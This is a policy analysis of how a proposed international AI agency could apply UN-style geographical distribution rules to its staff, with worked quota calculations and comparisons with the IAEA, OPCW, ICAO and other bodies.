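An AI agency could easily end up with the same arrangement. The United States might expect to supply the head of model evaluation, and China the head of data-centre verification, even with nothing about it in the statute. A ban on same-country successors would help, but the agency would need an exception for cases where nobody from another country could do the job. Carver wants the Secretary-General to explain every departure from the rule promptly and in public, which would at least make it harder for exceptions to become routine.

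The rule against reserving posts does not prohibit overall targets. UN heads of department have pledged to fill at least half of their vacancies in geographical posts with applicants from unrepresented or underrepresented states, according to *Geographical diversity*, another page of the staff selection manual. Such a target is probably lawful as long as every vacancy stays open to everyone. But a unit with two vacancies a year would have to give one to an applicant from these states, and its manager might be tempted to decide in advance which vacancy.

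### Two candidates for an evaluation post

Suppose the model agency is hiring someone to design tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models. A panel scores applicants out of 100 and considers anyone with at least 75 suitable. An American who has worked at a leading AI company scores 90. A Ghanaian who has published good work on open models scores 82. The agency employs more Americans than its upper limit allows and no Ghanaians.

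| Reading | Suitable from 75 | Suitable from 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Geography breaks ties | American | American |
| Geography can decide among suitable candidates | Either, at the head's discretion | American |
| Wide recruitment is part of competence | Ghanaian, if she adds enough that the team lacks | Ghanaian, if the addition also takes her past 85 |

Interview scores are imprecise, which makes the tie-break result less certain. If two panels would often differ by ten points over the same person, an eight-point gap between candidates may not reflect a real difference, and the agency could reasonably call it a tie. A tie-break rule therefore needs to define a tie. Otherwise, managers will decide for themselves what counts as one.

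Under the threshold reading, the outcome depends almost entirely on the pass mark. Raising it from 75 to 85 takes the decision away from the head of the agency. It would be safer for technical staff to set the mark for each post before anyone applies, since afterwards they would know which candidate would benefit from each mark.

The last row depends on the Ghanaian candidate's skills. Perhaps she can check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hausa or Twi, and nobody on the team can. This is a professional skill, so if the vacancy notice had asked for it, the panel would have scored it and she might have won on merit alone. If the panel brought it up only after the interviews, its case would be weaker because it would seem to be changing the criteria to suit her.

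The UN's tribunals would probably uphold her appointment with a pass mark of 75, provided the agency considered both candidates fairly and the head recorded the reason at the time. They would probably reject it if the agency had told Americans not to apply. If she had scored 70, none of the three readings would justify choosing her unless the panel had undervalued a skill the post required.

### The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies

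The two technical agencies that an AI agency would most resemble have staffing clauses that differ slightly from the Charter's. Article VII.D of the IAEA's statute requires "technical competence", where the Charter requires only "competence". It makes geography explicitly "subject to" that consideration, which brings it closer to the tie-break reading. It also requires due regard for members' contributions to the agency. A similar rule in an AI agency could favour American and Chinese candidates, whose governments might provide much of the money, computing power and access to models.

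The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites, hires staff under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The staffing clause repeats the Charter's two sentences almost word for word, but adds that only citizens of member states may serve as inspectors, professional staff or clerical staff. This gives states a reason to join, but an AI agency with the same rule would have far fewer experts to hire from if one of the two leading AI powers stayed out. Without China, for instance, it would lose access to perhaps half of the authors at the main AI conference. It would also be unable to hire Taiwanese chip engineers who held no other citizenship, unless the treaty made special provision for them.

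### Wording for an AI agency

Drafters of an AI agency's statute could copy one of these clauses or settle the argument themselves. The main options differ in how much freedom they would give the head of the agency.

| Wording | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| "Due regard" to geography, as in the Charter | Weighing geography among suitable candidates, with the limits left to tribunals |
| Geography "subject to" technical competence, as at the IAEA | Much the same, but a rejected top candidate would have a stronger complaint |
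| Preference "between equally qualified candidates" | Using geography only to break ties |
| The head "may prefer" underrepresented nationals who meet a published standard | Openly choosing the 82 over the 90 |
| The head "shall prefer" underrepresented nationals who meet that standard | No choice: the 82 would have to win |
| Named posts reserved for a country or region | Refusing to consider anyone else |

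If the rule used "shall" instead of "may", an American could get an evaluation post only if no suitable applicant came from an underrepresented state, which would in effect be a quota. "May" leaves the agency free to choose and, unlike the Charter's wording, makes clear to candidates that the best score does not guarantee the job.

Reserved posts could be lawful if the agency had its own treaty. The Estabial ruling was based on the text of the UN Charter, and states founding a separate organisation could agree on different text. An agency inside the UN secretariat would be bound by the Charter. It would also come under the UN's tribunals, while a separate agency could accept the jurisdiction of the ILO's tribunal, as the IAEA and the OPCW have done.

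The drafters should also define "geographical basis". One of the High Commissioner's four reasons relied on regional groups, which the UN's staffing provisions do not mention. An AI agency would have many candidates who hold one country's passport, trained in a second and work in a third. Nationality is easier to check than where someone trained or works. If the drafters want experience of particular languages or of how people use AI in particular regions, they can make that experience a job requirement, which candidates of any nationality could meet.

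A temporary clause may be the most useful addition. It could let the agency hire quickly from the leading countries at first, then give nationals of other countries an advantage in recruitment for, say, five years. The Spangenberg ruling suggests that the clause would be easier to defend if the statute fixed its end date from the start.

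## Calculating national shares for a 300-post agency

A clause that favours some nationalities in recruitment needs a way to decide which ones. The model agency could copy the formula behind the UN's desirable ranges, but that formula was designed for thousands of posts and gives some odd results with 300.

### The formula step by step

UN officials start with the number of geographical posts, the professional posts they count when measuring a country's representation. They round this number down to the nearest hundred to get the base figure. There were 5,127 geographical posts in late 2024, after the General Assembly had widened the definition of the term, so the base figure was 5,100.

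They then divide the base figure into three parts, as the United Nations explained in 2018. Member states share 40 per cent of the posts equally. Another 55 per cent follows each state's contribution to the regular budget, the part of the UN's costs that members must pay, and the last 5 per cent follows population. A state's three shares add up to its midpoint. With 193 members and a base figure of B:

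midpoint = (0.40 × B ÷ 193) + (0.55 × B × share of budget) + (0.05 × B × share of population)

The range extends 15 per cent either side of the midpoint. For a state with a midpoint of 10, that would be only 1.5 posts each way, so a couple of resignations could change its status. The Assembly therefore set a minimum flexibility of 4.8 posts in 1988, which was the equal share at the time minus two, or (0.40 × 2,700 ÷ 159) − 2. It also decided that no upper limit could be below 14, although the same arithmetic gives 12.

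These minimums stayed the same for decades while the UN gained posts and members. Since January 2024, officials have had to update the limits every year. The minimum flexibility is now (0.40 × 5,100 ÷ 193) − 2, or about 8.6 posts. Because two is subtracted, a state with almost nothing beyond its equal share always has a lower limit of two posts.

Finally, officials count each state's nationals in geographical posts. A state with none is unrepresented, one below its lower limit is underrepresented, and one above its upper limit is overrepresented.

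The formula reproduces the ranges published in the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). The calculation below uses world population shares of 4.2 per cent for the United States, 18.4 per cent for China and 0.7 per cent for Kenya.

| State | Equal share | From budget | From population | Midpoint | Range | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.6 | 617.1 | 10.7 | 638.4 | 543–734 | 435 |
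| China | 10.6 | 427.9 | 46.9 | 485.4 | 413–558 | 152 |
| Kenya | 10.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.2 | 5–22 | 88 |

Kenya's range is a useful check on the minimum flexibility. With the old figure of 4.8 it would have been 8–18.

Wherever the rest of this section applies the formula to other numbers, the calculations are this report's own.

### Why both AI powers count as underrepresented

In late 2024 the two countries with the most AI experts were below their lower limits, the United States by 108 staff and China by 261. Kenya, which hosts a large UN office in Nairobi, was 66 above its upper limit. The formula does not include where experts are. More than 95 per cent of the American midpoint comes from the budget contribution, so a country that pays a lot is underrepresented unless it also supplies a lot of staff.

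Both gaps grew by 87 posts during 2024, according to the United Nations' *Состав Секретариата* (2025), the Secretary-General's annual report on staff. At the end of the year China was 258 short and the United States 113 short, which implies 155 Chinese and 430 American staff. The American gap grew because the wider definition of geographical posts raised the country's lower limit by about 140, while the number of Americans counted rose by only about 50.

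Vacancies also explain much of the American shortfall. Officials calculate the ranges from all geographical posts, including vacant ones, but can count only the staff in place. At the end of 2024, 906 of the posts were vacant, and staff whose contracts did not count held another 307. Only about 4,060 people counted towards midpoints that added up to 5,100. With a base figure of 4,000, the American lower limit would have been about 426, and the 430 Americans would have been within range. China's lower limit would have been about 324, still more than twice its actual staff, so its underrepresentation is much harder to attribute to vacancies.

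China's gap has probably grown since then. Its peacekeeping rate, published by the United Nations, implies that it paid about 15.25 per cent of the regular budget until the end of 2024. It now pays 20.004 per cent. With the base figure still at 5,100, this change alone would raise its lower limit from 413 to about 526.

An AI agency inside the UN secretariat could therefore hire many Americans and Chinese and still improve the UN's figures. If the UN added 300 posts and filled them with 140 Americans and 160 Chinese, both countries would remain below their lower limits, and the agency would employ no one from anywhere else. A range calculated for a whole secretariat does very little to make one small part of it international, so the calculations below treat the model agency as a separate organisation with its own ranges.

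### The shares at 300 posts

The United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gives the current scale of contributions, which covers 2025 to 2027. The United States pays 22 per cent, the highest rate allowed, and the poorest and smallest states pay as little as 0.001 per cent. If the model agency used the same scale, 120 of its 300 posts would be shared equally, 165 by contribution and 15 by population.

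| State or group | Equal share | From budget | From population | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 36.30 | 0.63 | 37.6 |
| China | 0.62 | 33.01 | 2.76 | 36.4 |
| Japan | 0.62 | 11.43 | 0.24 | 12.3 |
| India | 0.62 | 1.82 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Kenya | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Tuvalu | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| 54 African states together | 33.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 38.2 |

The United States and China would have midpoints of about 37.6 and 36.4 posts, or 74 together, just under a quarter of the agency. All of Africa would have about as many as the United States. India has more people than China but would have a seventh as many posts, because it pays only 1.1 per cent of the budget.

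Countries that pay large contributions have good reason to like this formula. According to the United Nations, an American delegate told the Assembly's budget committee in 2025 that he would defend the desirable ranges against a rival idea of geographical balance, which he considered vague and discriminatory. An AI agency that adopted the UN formula would at least be using one that the United States has said it supports.

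The closest real counterpart to the model agency is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. It had 284 geographical posts and 193 member states at the end of 2024 (ICAO, 2025). ICAO uses a different formula, which two UN inspectors describe in *Comparison of Methods of Calculating Equitable Geographical Distribution* (Bouayad-Agha and Hernández, 1996). Every state has a desirable level of at least one post, but ICAO sets aside posts for only two-thirds of the states because it assumes that the rest will have nobody on the staff at any given time. It divides the remaining posts according to states' contributions.

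In the model agency, this method would set aside 129 posts and share out the other 171. The United States would get 39 and China 35, a combined 74, the same as under the UN formula. The method's weakness is that its desirable levels add up to more posts than exist; ICAO's total 333.

ICAO is far from its targets. It has eight Americans against a desirable level of 35, and seven Chinese against 22. Canada, which hosts the headquarters in Montreal, has 46 against a desirable level of four. ICAO has no nationals from 107 states, or 55 per cent of its membership. In 2024 it hired only nine people from outside for geographical posts. At that rate, hiring one person from each of the 107 would take about twelve years, even if ICAO hired nobody else and none of its other states lost their last national.

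ICAO's record suggests that an upper limit on Americans and Chinese might never affect hiring for much of the model agency's staff, because setting a target of 37 posts does not guarantee 37 good applicants. But ICAO can find aviation specialists in many countries, while the model agency has only a few countries from which to recruit its evaluation team.

### Why the minimum flexibility fails

The UN formula stops working for the smallest states. Their equal share is 0.62 of a post, and subtracting two leaves a minimum flexibility of −1.38. The minimum is negative in any organisation with 193 members and fewer than 965 geographical posts. A negative minimum has no effect, so only the 15 per cent flexibility applies, which gives Tuvalu a range of 0.53 to 0.72. Both ends round to one, so Tuvalu would be within its range only if it had exactly one national on the staff.

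Going back to the fixed minimums of 1988 would have the opposite result. The range for the smallest states would be 0–14, so 22 of them could fill the whole agency without any being overrepresented. Only the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Italy would have a lower limit of one or more. No other state could be underrepresented, so the ranges would give recruiters no reason to look for candidates outside those seven.

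Other organisations have adapted the formula to smaller staffs. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) used a base figure of 400 posts in the 1990s. It kept the UN's three weights, dropped the minimum flexibility and rounded both limits up to the next whole number. The World Health Organization (WHO) converted the UN's minimums into percentages of its total posts (0.18 per cent for flexibility and 0.52 per cent for the upper limit). It also required every lower limit to be at least one.

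The International Labour Organization (ILO) reserved one post for each state that paid 0.2 per cent of the budget or less, and allowed each of these states a maximum of two. It divided the remaining posts according to contributions. For a state that paid more than 10 per cent of the budget, the upper limit was its share of posts and the lower limit was 25 per cent below that share.

The table applies each rule to the model agency. The last column adds up the lower limits of all 193 states.

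| Rule | Range for the smallest states | Posts needed to reach every lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN, updated (15 per cent only) | 1–1 | About 310 |
| UN, fixed minimums of 1988 | 0–14 | About 80 |
| UNIDO | 1–1 | About 320 |
| WHO, scaled to 300 posts | 1–2 | About 310 |
| ILO, with at least one post per state | 1–2 | About 285 |

Three of the rules would need more posts than the agency has, so some states would be below their lower limits however well it recruited. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández concluded from UNIDO's example that the UN system was viable for organisations with relatively few posts. But UNIDO had 400 posts for 167 states, so the posts divided equally among members came to almost one per state. With 193 members, the model agency would need 483 posts for that share to reach one per state.

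The ILO's rule just fits within 300 posts, mainly because it lets the largest contributors fall 25 per cent short of their shares. It still leaves only about 15 posts to spare. Recruiters would also have to find a suitable person from every country in the world, and ICAO's experience suggests that they would not manage this.

A more workable rule would give the smallest states a range of 0–2 and keep the 15 per cent for states with larger midpoints. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández also suggested that small organisations could measure representation over several years. A midpoint of 0.62 would then mean that a state should have one national on the staff for about six years in every ten. This target makes sense, and the agency could meet it by rotating posts among small states. However, rotation would depend on regular turnover, and staff with permanent contracts could easily stay for 25 years.

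### How many specialists the quota allows

The combined American and Chinese midpoint of 74 posts covers all staff from those countries, including lawyers and managers. It restricts the agency more if more of its posts require rare expertise. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified specialists are American or Chinese, in line with the conference data, and the agency hires specialists in that proportion. If it hires nobody from the two countries for other posts, it reaches the midpoint at about 105 specialists, since 70 per cent of 105 is 73.5.

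This break-even point depends on the assumed share. The last column uses the upper limits of the two ranges, which total 85 posts.

| American and Chinese share of specialists | Specialist posts at the combined midpoint | Specialist posts at the combined upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 147 | 170 |
| 60% | 123 | 141 |
| 70% | 105 | 121 |
| 80% | 92 | 106 |
| 90% | 82 | 94 |

An evaluation team of 60 would fit well within the quota even if 90 per cent of its members came from the few countries where expertise is concentrated. If the agency also needed specialists in chip design and model security, the total number of specialists might approach 100, and the quota might begin to constrain hiring. A quota on the whole agency is therefore less of an obstacle than the distribution of talent suggests, as long as specialists make up no more than about a third of the staff.

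However, the table depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that Americans and Chinese hold none of the other posts. Neither government would be likely to accept this, since both would probably want some of the senior management jobs. If Americans and Chinese held just 10 per cent of the other posts, the break-even point at a 70 per cent share would drop from 105 specialists to 73.

It also assumes that the 70 per cent divides about evenly between the two countries. A UN-style quota applies to each country separately, so unused American posts could not be used to hire Chinese specialists. If 50 per cent of the specialists were Chinese and 20 per cent American, the agency would reach China's midpoint at 72 specialist posts. If the shares were reversed, which may be more accurate for evaluation, it would reach the American midpoint at 75 specialist posts.

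If the agency applied the quota within each department, it would conflict with hiring in proportion to talent. Whatever the size of the department, the combined midpoint for the United States and China is just under 25 per cent of posts, and the upper limit is about 28 per cent. The two countries supply 70 per cent of the specialists, so a technical department of 100 hired in proportion to talent would have 70 Americans and Chinese, but the ranges would allow only 28.

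Even then, competence would not necessarily suffer. The break-even point shows when the agency has to stop hiring in proportion to the talent, not when it has to hire people who cannot do the job. The other 72 posts would go to the 30 per cent of specialists who come from other countries. If only 200 people in the world were qualified, that would be 60 people, and the agency could not fill the posts even if it hired them all. If 5,000 were qualified, it would have 1,500 to choose from. It might have to pass over some stronger Americans and Chinese, but the team could still be very good. Nobody knows the real number of qualified people, and it would differ for each skill.

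### Changing the weights

Governments that wanted fewer Americans and Chinese could ask for more of the posts to be divided equally among member states. The UN report of 2018 tested two such changes on the secretariat. Raising the weight of membership from 40 to 55 per cent, and reducing that of contributions to match, would have increased the number of states within range from 116 to 130 without any new appointments, because more states' existing staff numbers would have fallen within their new ranges.

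Other organisations have used widely varying weights. According to WHO, contributions were the only factor common to all the formulas it compared, and only the UN, UNIDO and WHO itself combined contributions, membership and population. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández found that the IAEA had no official quota but made unofficial calculations from contributions alone, while the Universal Postal Union considered only membership and shared its posts among regions. The table applies these weights to the model agency country by country, using the UN's scale of contributions and a 70 per cent share of specialists.

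| Weights: membership / contribution / population | US midpoint | China midpoint | Smallest state | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 (IAEA, unofficial) | 66.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 180 |
| 40 / 55 / 5 (UN) | 37.6 | 36.4 | 0.6 | 105 |
| 45 / 50 / 5 (tested in 2018) | 34.3 | 33.5 | 0.7 | 96 |
| 55 / 40 / 5 (tested in 2018) | 27.9 | 27.6 | 0.9 | 79 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 (UNESCO, 1990s) | 20.9 | 19.1 | 1.1 | 57 |
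| 100 / 0 / 0 (Universal Postal Union) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 |

The moderate changes leave the agency somewhat less room for specialists and do little for small states. Raising the membership weight from 40 to 55 per cent takes about 18 posts from the United States and China and raises the smallest states from 0.6 to 0.9 of a post. The weight would have to be about 64 per cent for every state to have a midpoint of at least one post. At that weight, the break-even point would be well below 80 specialists, and the United States and China would have little reason to agree, because they would be paying 42 per cent of the budget for about 15 per cent of the posts.

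Drafters could instead add a factor that reflects the agency's needs. The UN report of 2018 also tested shifting half the weight of contributions, 27.5 per cent, to states that supply troops and police for peacekeeping. An AI agency could do the same with each country's share of AI researchers. If the United States and China each had 35 per cent of researchers, their combined midpoint would rise from 74 to 97 posts and the break-even point from 105 to 138.

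This would ease the shortage of specialist posts, but it would shrink the shares of states that already have few experts and few posts. Governments would also argue over which count of researchers to use, because the available counts differ enormously. The Assembly has had the proposal for a troop factor since at least 2004 and has not adopted it.

The agency could also weight posts by seniority. The Food and Agriculture Organization counted the most junior professional grade as one point, a senior specialist as eight and a deputy director-general as 15. Under the ordinary UN formula, a junior analyst and a head of department both count as one, so a country could stay within its range and still hold most of the influential jobs. Weighting would correct this, but the American and Chinese shares would run out faster if most of the specialists from those countries were senior.

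### If one power stays outside

The United States or China might refuse to join. Under a citizenship rule like the OPCW's, the other country's citizens would make up a larger share of the eligible specialists. If each country had 35 per cent of the specialists and China stayed out, Americans would be 35 of the remaining 65, or 54 per cent.

The American midpoint would rise too, but by less. How much less depends on whether the agency kept the UN's 22 per cent ceiling on contributions.

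| Members | Contribution of the remaining power | Its midpoint | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States without China, no ceiling | 27.5% | 46.8 | 86 |
| United States without China, ceiling kept | 22.0% | 37.7 | 70 |
| China without the United States, no ceiling | 25.6% | 45.8 | 85 |
| China without the United States, ceiling kept | 22.0% | 39.8 | 73 |

In every case the agency could hire fewer specialists in proportion to the talent than it could with both powers inside. Each power's posts help to accommodate its own specialists, and if one power were outside, its posts would go to other members.

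Much of the benefit would go to other rich states. If China stayed out and the ceiling remained, every member except the United States would have to pay about a third more to cover China's contribution. Japan's midpoint would rise from 12.3 posts to 16.3. Kenya's would stay at about 0.8, because Kenya pays so little that a third more would make almost no difference.

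## Choosing which posts count and how strict the rule is

The calculations so far have included all 300 of the model agency's professional posts. The founders could exclude some posts, and specialists in those posts would not use up any of their country's share. The founders would also have to decide what should happen when a country falls outside its range, which has very little consequence at most organisations.

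### An exemption for technical posts

The UN does not count language posts, which it fills by competitive examination, or posts funded from outside the regular budget toward a country's range. The language posts are the obvious precedent for AI posts, because their qualified candidates also come mostly from a few countries. Most people who can translate professionally into Chinese are Chinese, so if those posts counted, they would take up part of China's range without giving China much influence in the secretariat. The examination also gives other governments some assurance that nobody got the job because of their nationality.

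Evaluation posts are similar in some ways. The supply of candidates depends on where the industry developed, and the agency could test the skill directly. It might give applicants an unfamiliar model with a hidden dangerous ability and a week to find it, then hire whoever did best. An exemption would also leave room for Americans and Chinese in other jobs, since under the ordinary rule each evaluator from their country leaves one post fewer for its lawyers and managers.

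But anyone who knows both languages can check a translation, while an evaluator decides which tests to run and whether an odd result matters. A rival government that disliked the findings would look first at who had made those decisions, so an exemption would lift the geographical rule from the posts where nationality is most likely to cause a dispute. Language posts also draw staff from a variety of countries, since the UN has six official languages and people in dozens of countries speak Arabic, English, French or Spanish, whereas the exempt AI posts would go mostly to two countries.

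Suppose the model agency exempted an evaluation team of 60. The other 240 posts would still count, and the combined American and Chinese midpoint would fall from 74 to about 59. If Americans and Chinese also held 70 per cent of the exempt posts, that would add 42, for a total of 101. They would then have about a third of the agency instead of a quarter. The midpoint of the smallest states would drop from 0.62 of a post to 0.5. (An agency that also copied the UN's habit of rounding down to the nearest hundred would calculate its ranges from only 200 posts, so a small organisation should not round.)

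The agency would gain little from the exemption at this size, because a team of 60 already fits within the ordinary ranges. The exemption would help more if the agency needed 100 or more specialists, or if the two countries held many of its other posts.

Managers would also have a reason to call more and more posts technical. Someone who wanted to hire a former colleague for a policy job could add "experience of model evaluation" to the description. Basing the exemption on the method of selection would be safer than basing it on the post's subject. A post would be exempt only if applicants took an anonymous practical test and the agency appointed them in order of their results. The agency could still publish the nationalities of the people it hired this way.

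### What the 2024 widening changed

The General Assembly, by contrast, has recently counted more posts. From 1 January 2024 it included all professional posts on the regular budget except language posts. This added posts in special political missions (field missions and envoys' offices that deal with conflicts) and in the few peacekeeping operations that the regular budget pays for. The number of counted posts rose from 3,813 at the end of 2023 to 5,127 a year later, and the number of states within range rose from 103 to 123.

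Hiring accounted for little of this apparent progress. According to figures that the United Nations gave its budget advisory committee, 3,154 staff counted towards the ranges on 31 December 2023 and 3,901 on 31 January 2024. The total rose by 747 in that month, when the count began to include people who already worked for the UN, and by 13 over the rest of the year, to 3,914.

The UN was short of cash and had restricted recruitment. It reported that in 2024 it hired 104 people from outside for counted posts, while 215 left. Unrepresented and underrepresented states gained 35 people through outside hiring and lost 55 through departures. Staff who moved from uncounted to counted posts must have made up much of the difference.

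The number of states within range rose by a net 20. Seventeen states moved up into range from below, and a net eight moved down into range from above. Five others (Germany, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand) fell below their lower limits.

Many of these changes came from the revised ranges. For the smallest states, the lower limit fell from three posts to two and the upper limit rose from 14 to 19. Of the 17 states that moved from below their range to within it, 13 had been only one person short, so the smallest of them could enter the range without gaining any staff. Dominica had no one in a counted post in either year, but its shortfall fell from three people to two, as did those of 13 other unrepresented states. Higher upper limits probably also explain most of the moves from above the range to within it.

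Other states gained because the UN counted people it had not counted before. Andorra stopped being unrepresented when its one national in a special political mission began to count. Four other states also left the unrepresented group, Angola and Belize because the UN hired one person from each, and Brunei and Guinea-Bissau because an existing employee from each moved to a counted post. Working out exactly how many of the 20 states changed status because of the recount would require knowing every state's status at the end of January 2024, just after it happened. But the UN hired so few people that hiring can explain only a few of the changes.

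The UN would need another 654 people in counted posts to bring every state up to its lower limit, and 493 of them would have to be Chinese, Japanese or American. The General Assembly has encouraged the Secretary-General to work towards closing this gap by 2030. At the 2024 rate of 35 outside hires a year from states below their ranges, closing it would take almost 19 years, even if nobody left.

Widening the definition was still useful because it gives a somewhat truer picture of who works at the UN. In 2023 the UN had roughly 12,800 staff in the professional and higher grades, and only about a quarter of them counted. The new definition raises that share to about 30 per cent. But the change makes the 2023 and 2024 figures a poor basis for judging recruitment. If an AI agency changed its definition, it should publish results under both the old and new rules for at least a year.

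### The review of the ranges

The resolution that widened the count also requires a review of the system every five years. When the Assembly's budget committee discussed staffing in February 2026, the African Group asked for ways to count more posts and improve the method, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026). The group wants worked scenarios at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and fair representation in all posts, whoever pays for them.

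Russia made a related complaint that the Secretary-General's report on staffing reforms covered only "equitable geographical distribution", the balance within counted posts, and left out "equitable geographical representation", which also includes the rest of the workforce. The European Union asked for the current ranges to be implemented properly. So the main disagreement in the review may be more about which staff to count than about the weights in the formula.

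The review has not changed the rule so far. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* lists no text on human resources among those the committee adopted at the end of its second resumed session of 2026. In March 2025 the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had already regretted the lack of a substantive agreement, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*. If the options arrive on schedule, the present system will probably last until at least late 2027.

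Meanwhile, the UN is getting smaller. The staff unions' representative told the committee that nearly 3,000 posts had gone in a year. If many of these were geographical posts, the next annual update would reduce the lower limits of the bigger contributors. Some of those countries could then return to their ranges without any new appointments, the opposite of the widening's effect.

### Looser rules at the technical agencies

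The IAEA has no formal quota. In June 2025 it had 1,136 regular professional staff from 108 of its 180 member states, according to *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). The agency compares each region's staff with that region's share of contributions. By this measure, the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31.

These shortfalls are surprisingly small. The IAEA had 98 American professionals, less than 9 per cent of the total. If the United States pays about the same share of the IAEA's budget as of the UN's, 22 per cent, strict proportionality would give it about 250 posts. The IAEA must therefore be using a more lenient calculation, but it publishes only the results. A loose rule like this is easier for managers to work with, but other governments can't easily check it.

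The World Intellectual Property Organization sets ranges for regions instead of countries, which makes sense for an agency with a small staff. Recruiters at the model agency could work with a target of about 38 posts for Africa as a whole, but not with a fraction of a post for each African state.

But a regional total can hide a large imbalance between countries. ICAO, which totals its staffing figures by region as well as by state, classes North America as above its desirable level because it has 54 staff against a level of 38. Yet 46 of the 54 are Canadians, and the United States is far below its own level. Similarly, an AI agency could meet a range for Asia by hiring Indians, Japanese and Singaporeans but nobody from China.

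The World Health Organization's ranges for individual countries are formally stricter, but the model agency would have too few posts to meet every country's lower limit, as calculated earlier.

The table compares the results at three organisations. The UN figures include 146 staff whose posts do not count. They count because they joined through a programme for young professionals.

| Organisation | Rule | Counted staff | Counted staff per member state | Member states with counted staff |
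|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, end of 2024 | Range for each state | 4,060 | 21 | 176 of 193 (91%) |
| IAEA, June 2025 | No formal quota | 1,136 | 6.3 | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| ICAO, end of 2024 | Desirable level for each state | 256 | 1.3 | 86 of 193 (45%) |

The share of members with nationals on staff seems to depend more on an agency's size than on how strict its rule is. ICAO has a numerical target for every state and the IAEA has none, but the IAEA employs people from a larger share of its members because it has more than four times as many counted staff. Three organisations are too few to prove much, and their work differs. Still, the model agency would be about as small as ICAO, so it would probably employ nobody from around half of its members under any of these rules.

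Strictness also depends on what happens to managers who miss a target, and a target has little force if nobody reports on whether they meet it. In 2023 UN heads of department fell well short of their pledge to fill half of their geographical vacancies from unrepresented or underrepresented states. Nationals of these states received 43 of the 128 outside appointments and 59 of about 210 internal ones, or 30 per cent overall. The advisory committee noted "with concern" that the Secretary-General had not provided the information the Assembly wanted on managers' progress.

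The IAEA's record on gender shows that a target without legal force can work. Its head set a goal of equal numbers of women and men in the professional and higher grades. In the two years to June 2025, women received 148 of the 175 appointments to regular posts, and their share of professional staff reached 51.3 per cent. Over the same period, the share of regular staff from developing countries rose only from 32.4 to 34.9 per cent. The difference may come from the head's priorities or from the supply of suitable candidates. For an AI agency hiring people to evaluate frontier models, a shortage of candidates would probably be the bigger obstacle.

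### Working outside the count

Organisations can also avoid their own rule, often without meaning to, by using people it does not cover. This usually happens when the regular budget is tight and managers turn to donors, short contracts and consultants. It can still defeat the rule's purpose, because an agency could stay within every range while most of its technical staff came from two countries.

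| Route | Why the person does not count | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary contract | The post is geographical, but the contract gives no geographical status | Geographical posts held by staff without that status |
| Donor-funded post | The money comes from outside the regular budget | Professional staff by source of funds |
| Consultant or contractor | The person is not on the staff | Non-staff workers by nationality and time worked |
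| Free loan from a government or company | Another employer pays the person | People on loan, by nationality and employer |

At the UN, staff without geographical status held 256 geographical posts at the end of 2024, up from 174 five years earlier, partly because the wider definition brought in more posts with temporary staff. Another 51 posts went to people on limited appointments, who do not count either. These numbers are small beside 5,127 posts, but temporary staff may already be doing the work when a permanent vacancy comes up, which could give them an advantage over outsiders.

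Donor-funded posts are a much larger category. The UN had 6,979 staff of all grades in such posts at the end of 2023. At ICAO, the number of professionals in donor-funded posts grew from 59 to 71 between 2022 and 2024, while the number in established posts fell from 301 to 288. An AI agency might depend on donors even more. If a government or company offered to pay for a testing laboratory and its staff, the agency would be tempted to accept, and a rule like the UN's would not count those staff.

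Consultants and people on loan can outnumber the staff whose nationality counts. At the end of 2024, ICAO had 256 people in the posts it uses to measure geographical balance and 270 non-staff workers, made up of 187 consultants and contractors, 70 people on free loan and 13 paid for by trust funds. Over the whole year, 369 such non-staff workers spent some time there. At the year-end ratio, the model agency would have more than 300 non-staff workers alongside its 300 posts.

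The UN's non-staff workforce was equivalent to about 6,800 full-time people at the end of 2024, or 16 per cent of the total. According to UN Transcripts, the staff unions' representative objected in February 2026 to a proposal to extend the maximum length of non-staff contracts from six months to four and a half years. The advisory committee recommended a phased pilot with strict safeguards for individual contractors. Someone who works in an office for four and a half years is effectively doing a staff member's job, so the geographical count should include them.

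However, consultants do not always make an organisation less international. At its members' request, the IAEA publishes the nationality of the consultants it pays from its regular budget. In June 2025 it had 280 such consultants, and 43.6 per cent came from developing countries, compared with 34.9 per cent of regular staff. Americans made up about 4 per cent of the consultants, half their share of the staff. India had 23 consultants, more than any other country. A short contract may suit a specialist who cannot spend years in Vienna, and an AI agency could use such contracts to bring in people from countries with few experts.

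The IAEA's count of regular staff by nationality also excludes people on temporary assistance contracts and donor-funded staff, although its gender-balance figures include both. Governments also paid for 57 junior professional officers during the two years. The 16 countries with arrangements to fund them include the United States, China, Japan and several European states, but none in Africa or Latin America. Governments usually sponsor their own nationals under such schemes, so these posts probably favour countries that can afford them.

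An AI agency would have strong reasons to use all these routes. A frontier engineer might accept a year's contract but not a career on UN pay, and companies might rather lend people than lose them. Suppose the model agency filled its 300 posts in line with the ranges and hired 60 evaluators as consultants, 42 of them American or Chinese. Officially, the two countries would still hold 74 posts, or about 25 per cent. Counting consultants, they would supply 116 of the 360 professional staff, or 32 per cent, and their share of evaluation staff would be far higher.

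The simplest remedy would be to count people instead of posts. Everyone who did professional work for the agency for more than, say, six months would count, regardless of their contract or who paid them. This would be close to what the African Group wants at the UN. But the United States and China would reach their limits sooner, and the agency might have to turn down free help it badly needed.

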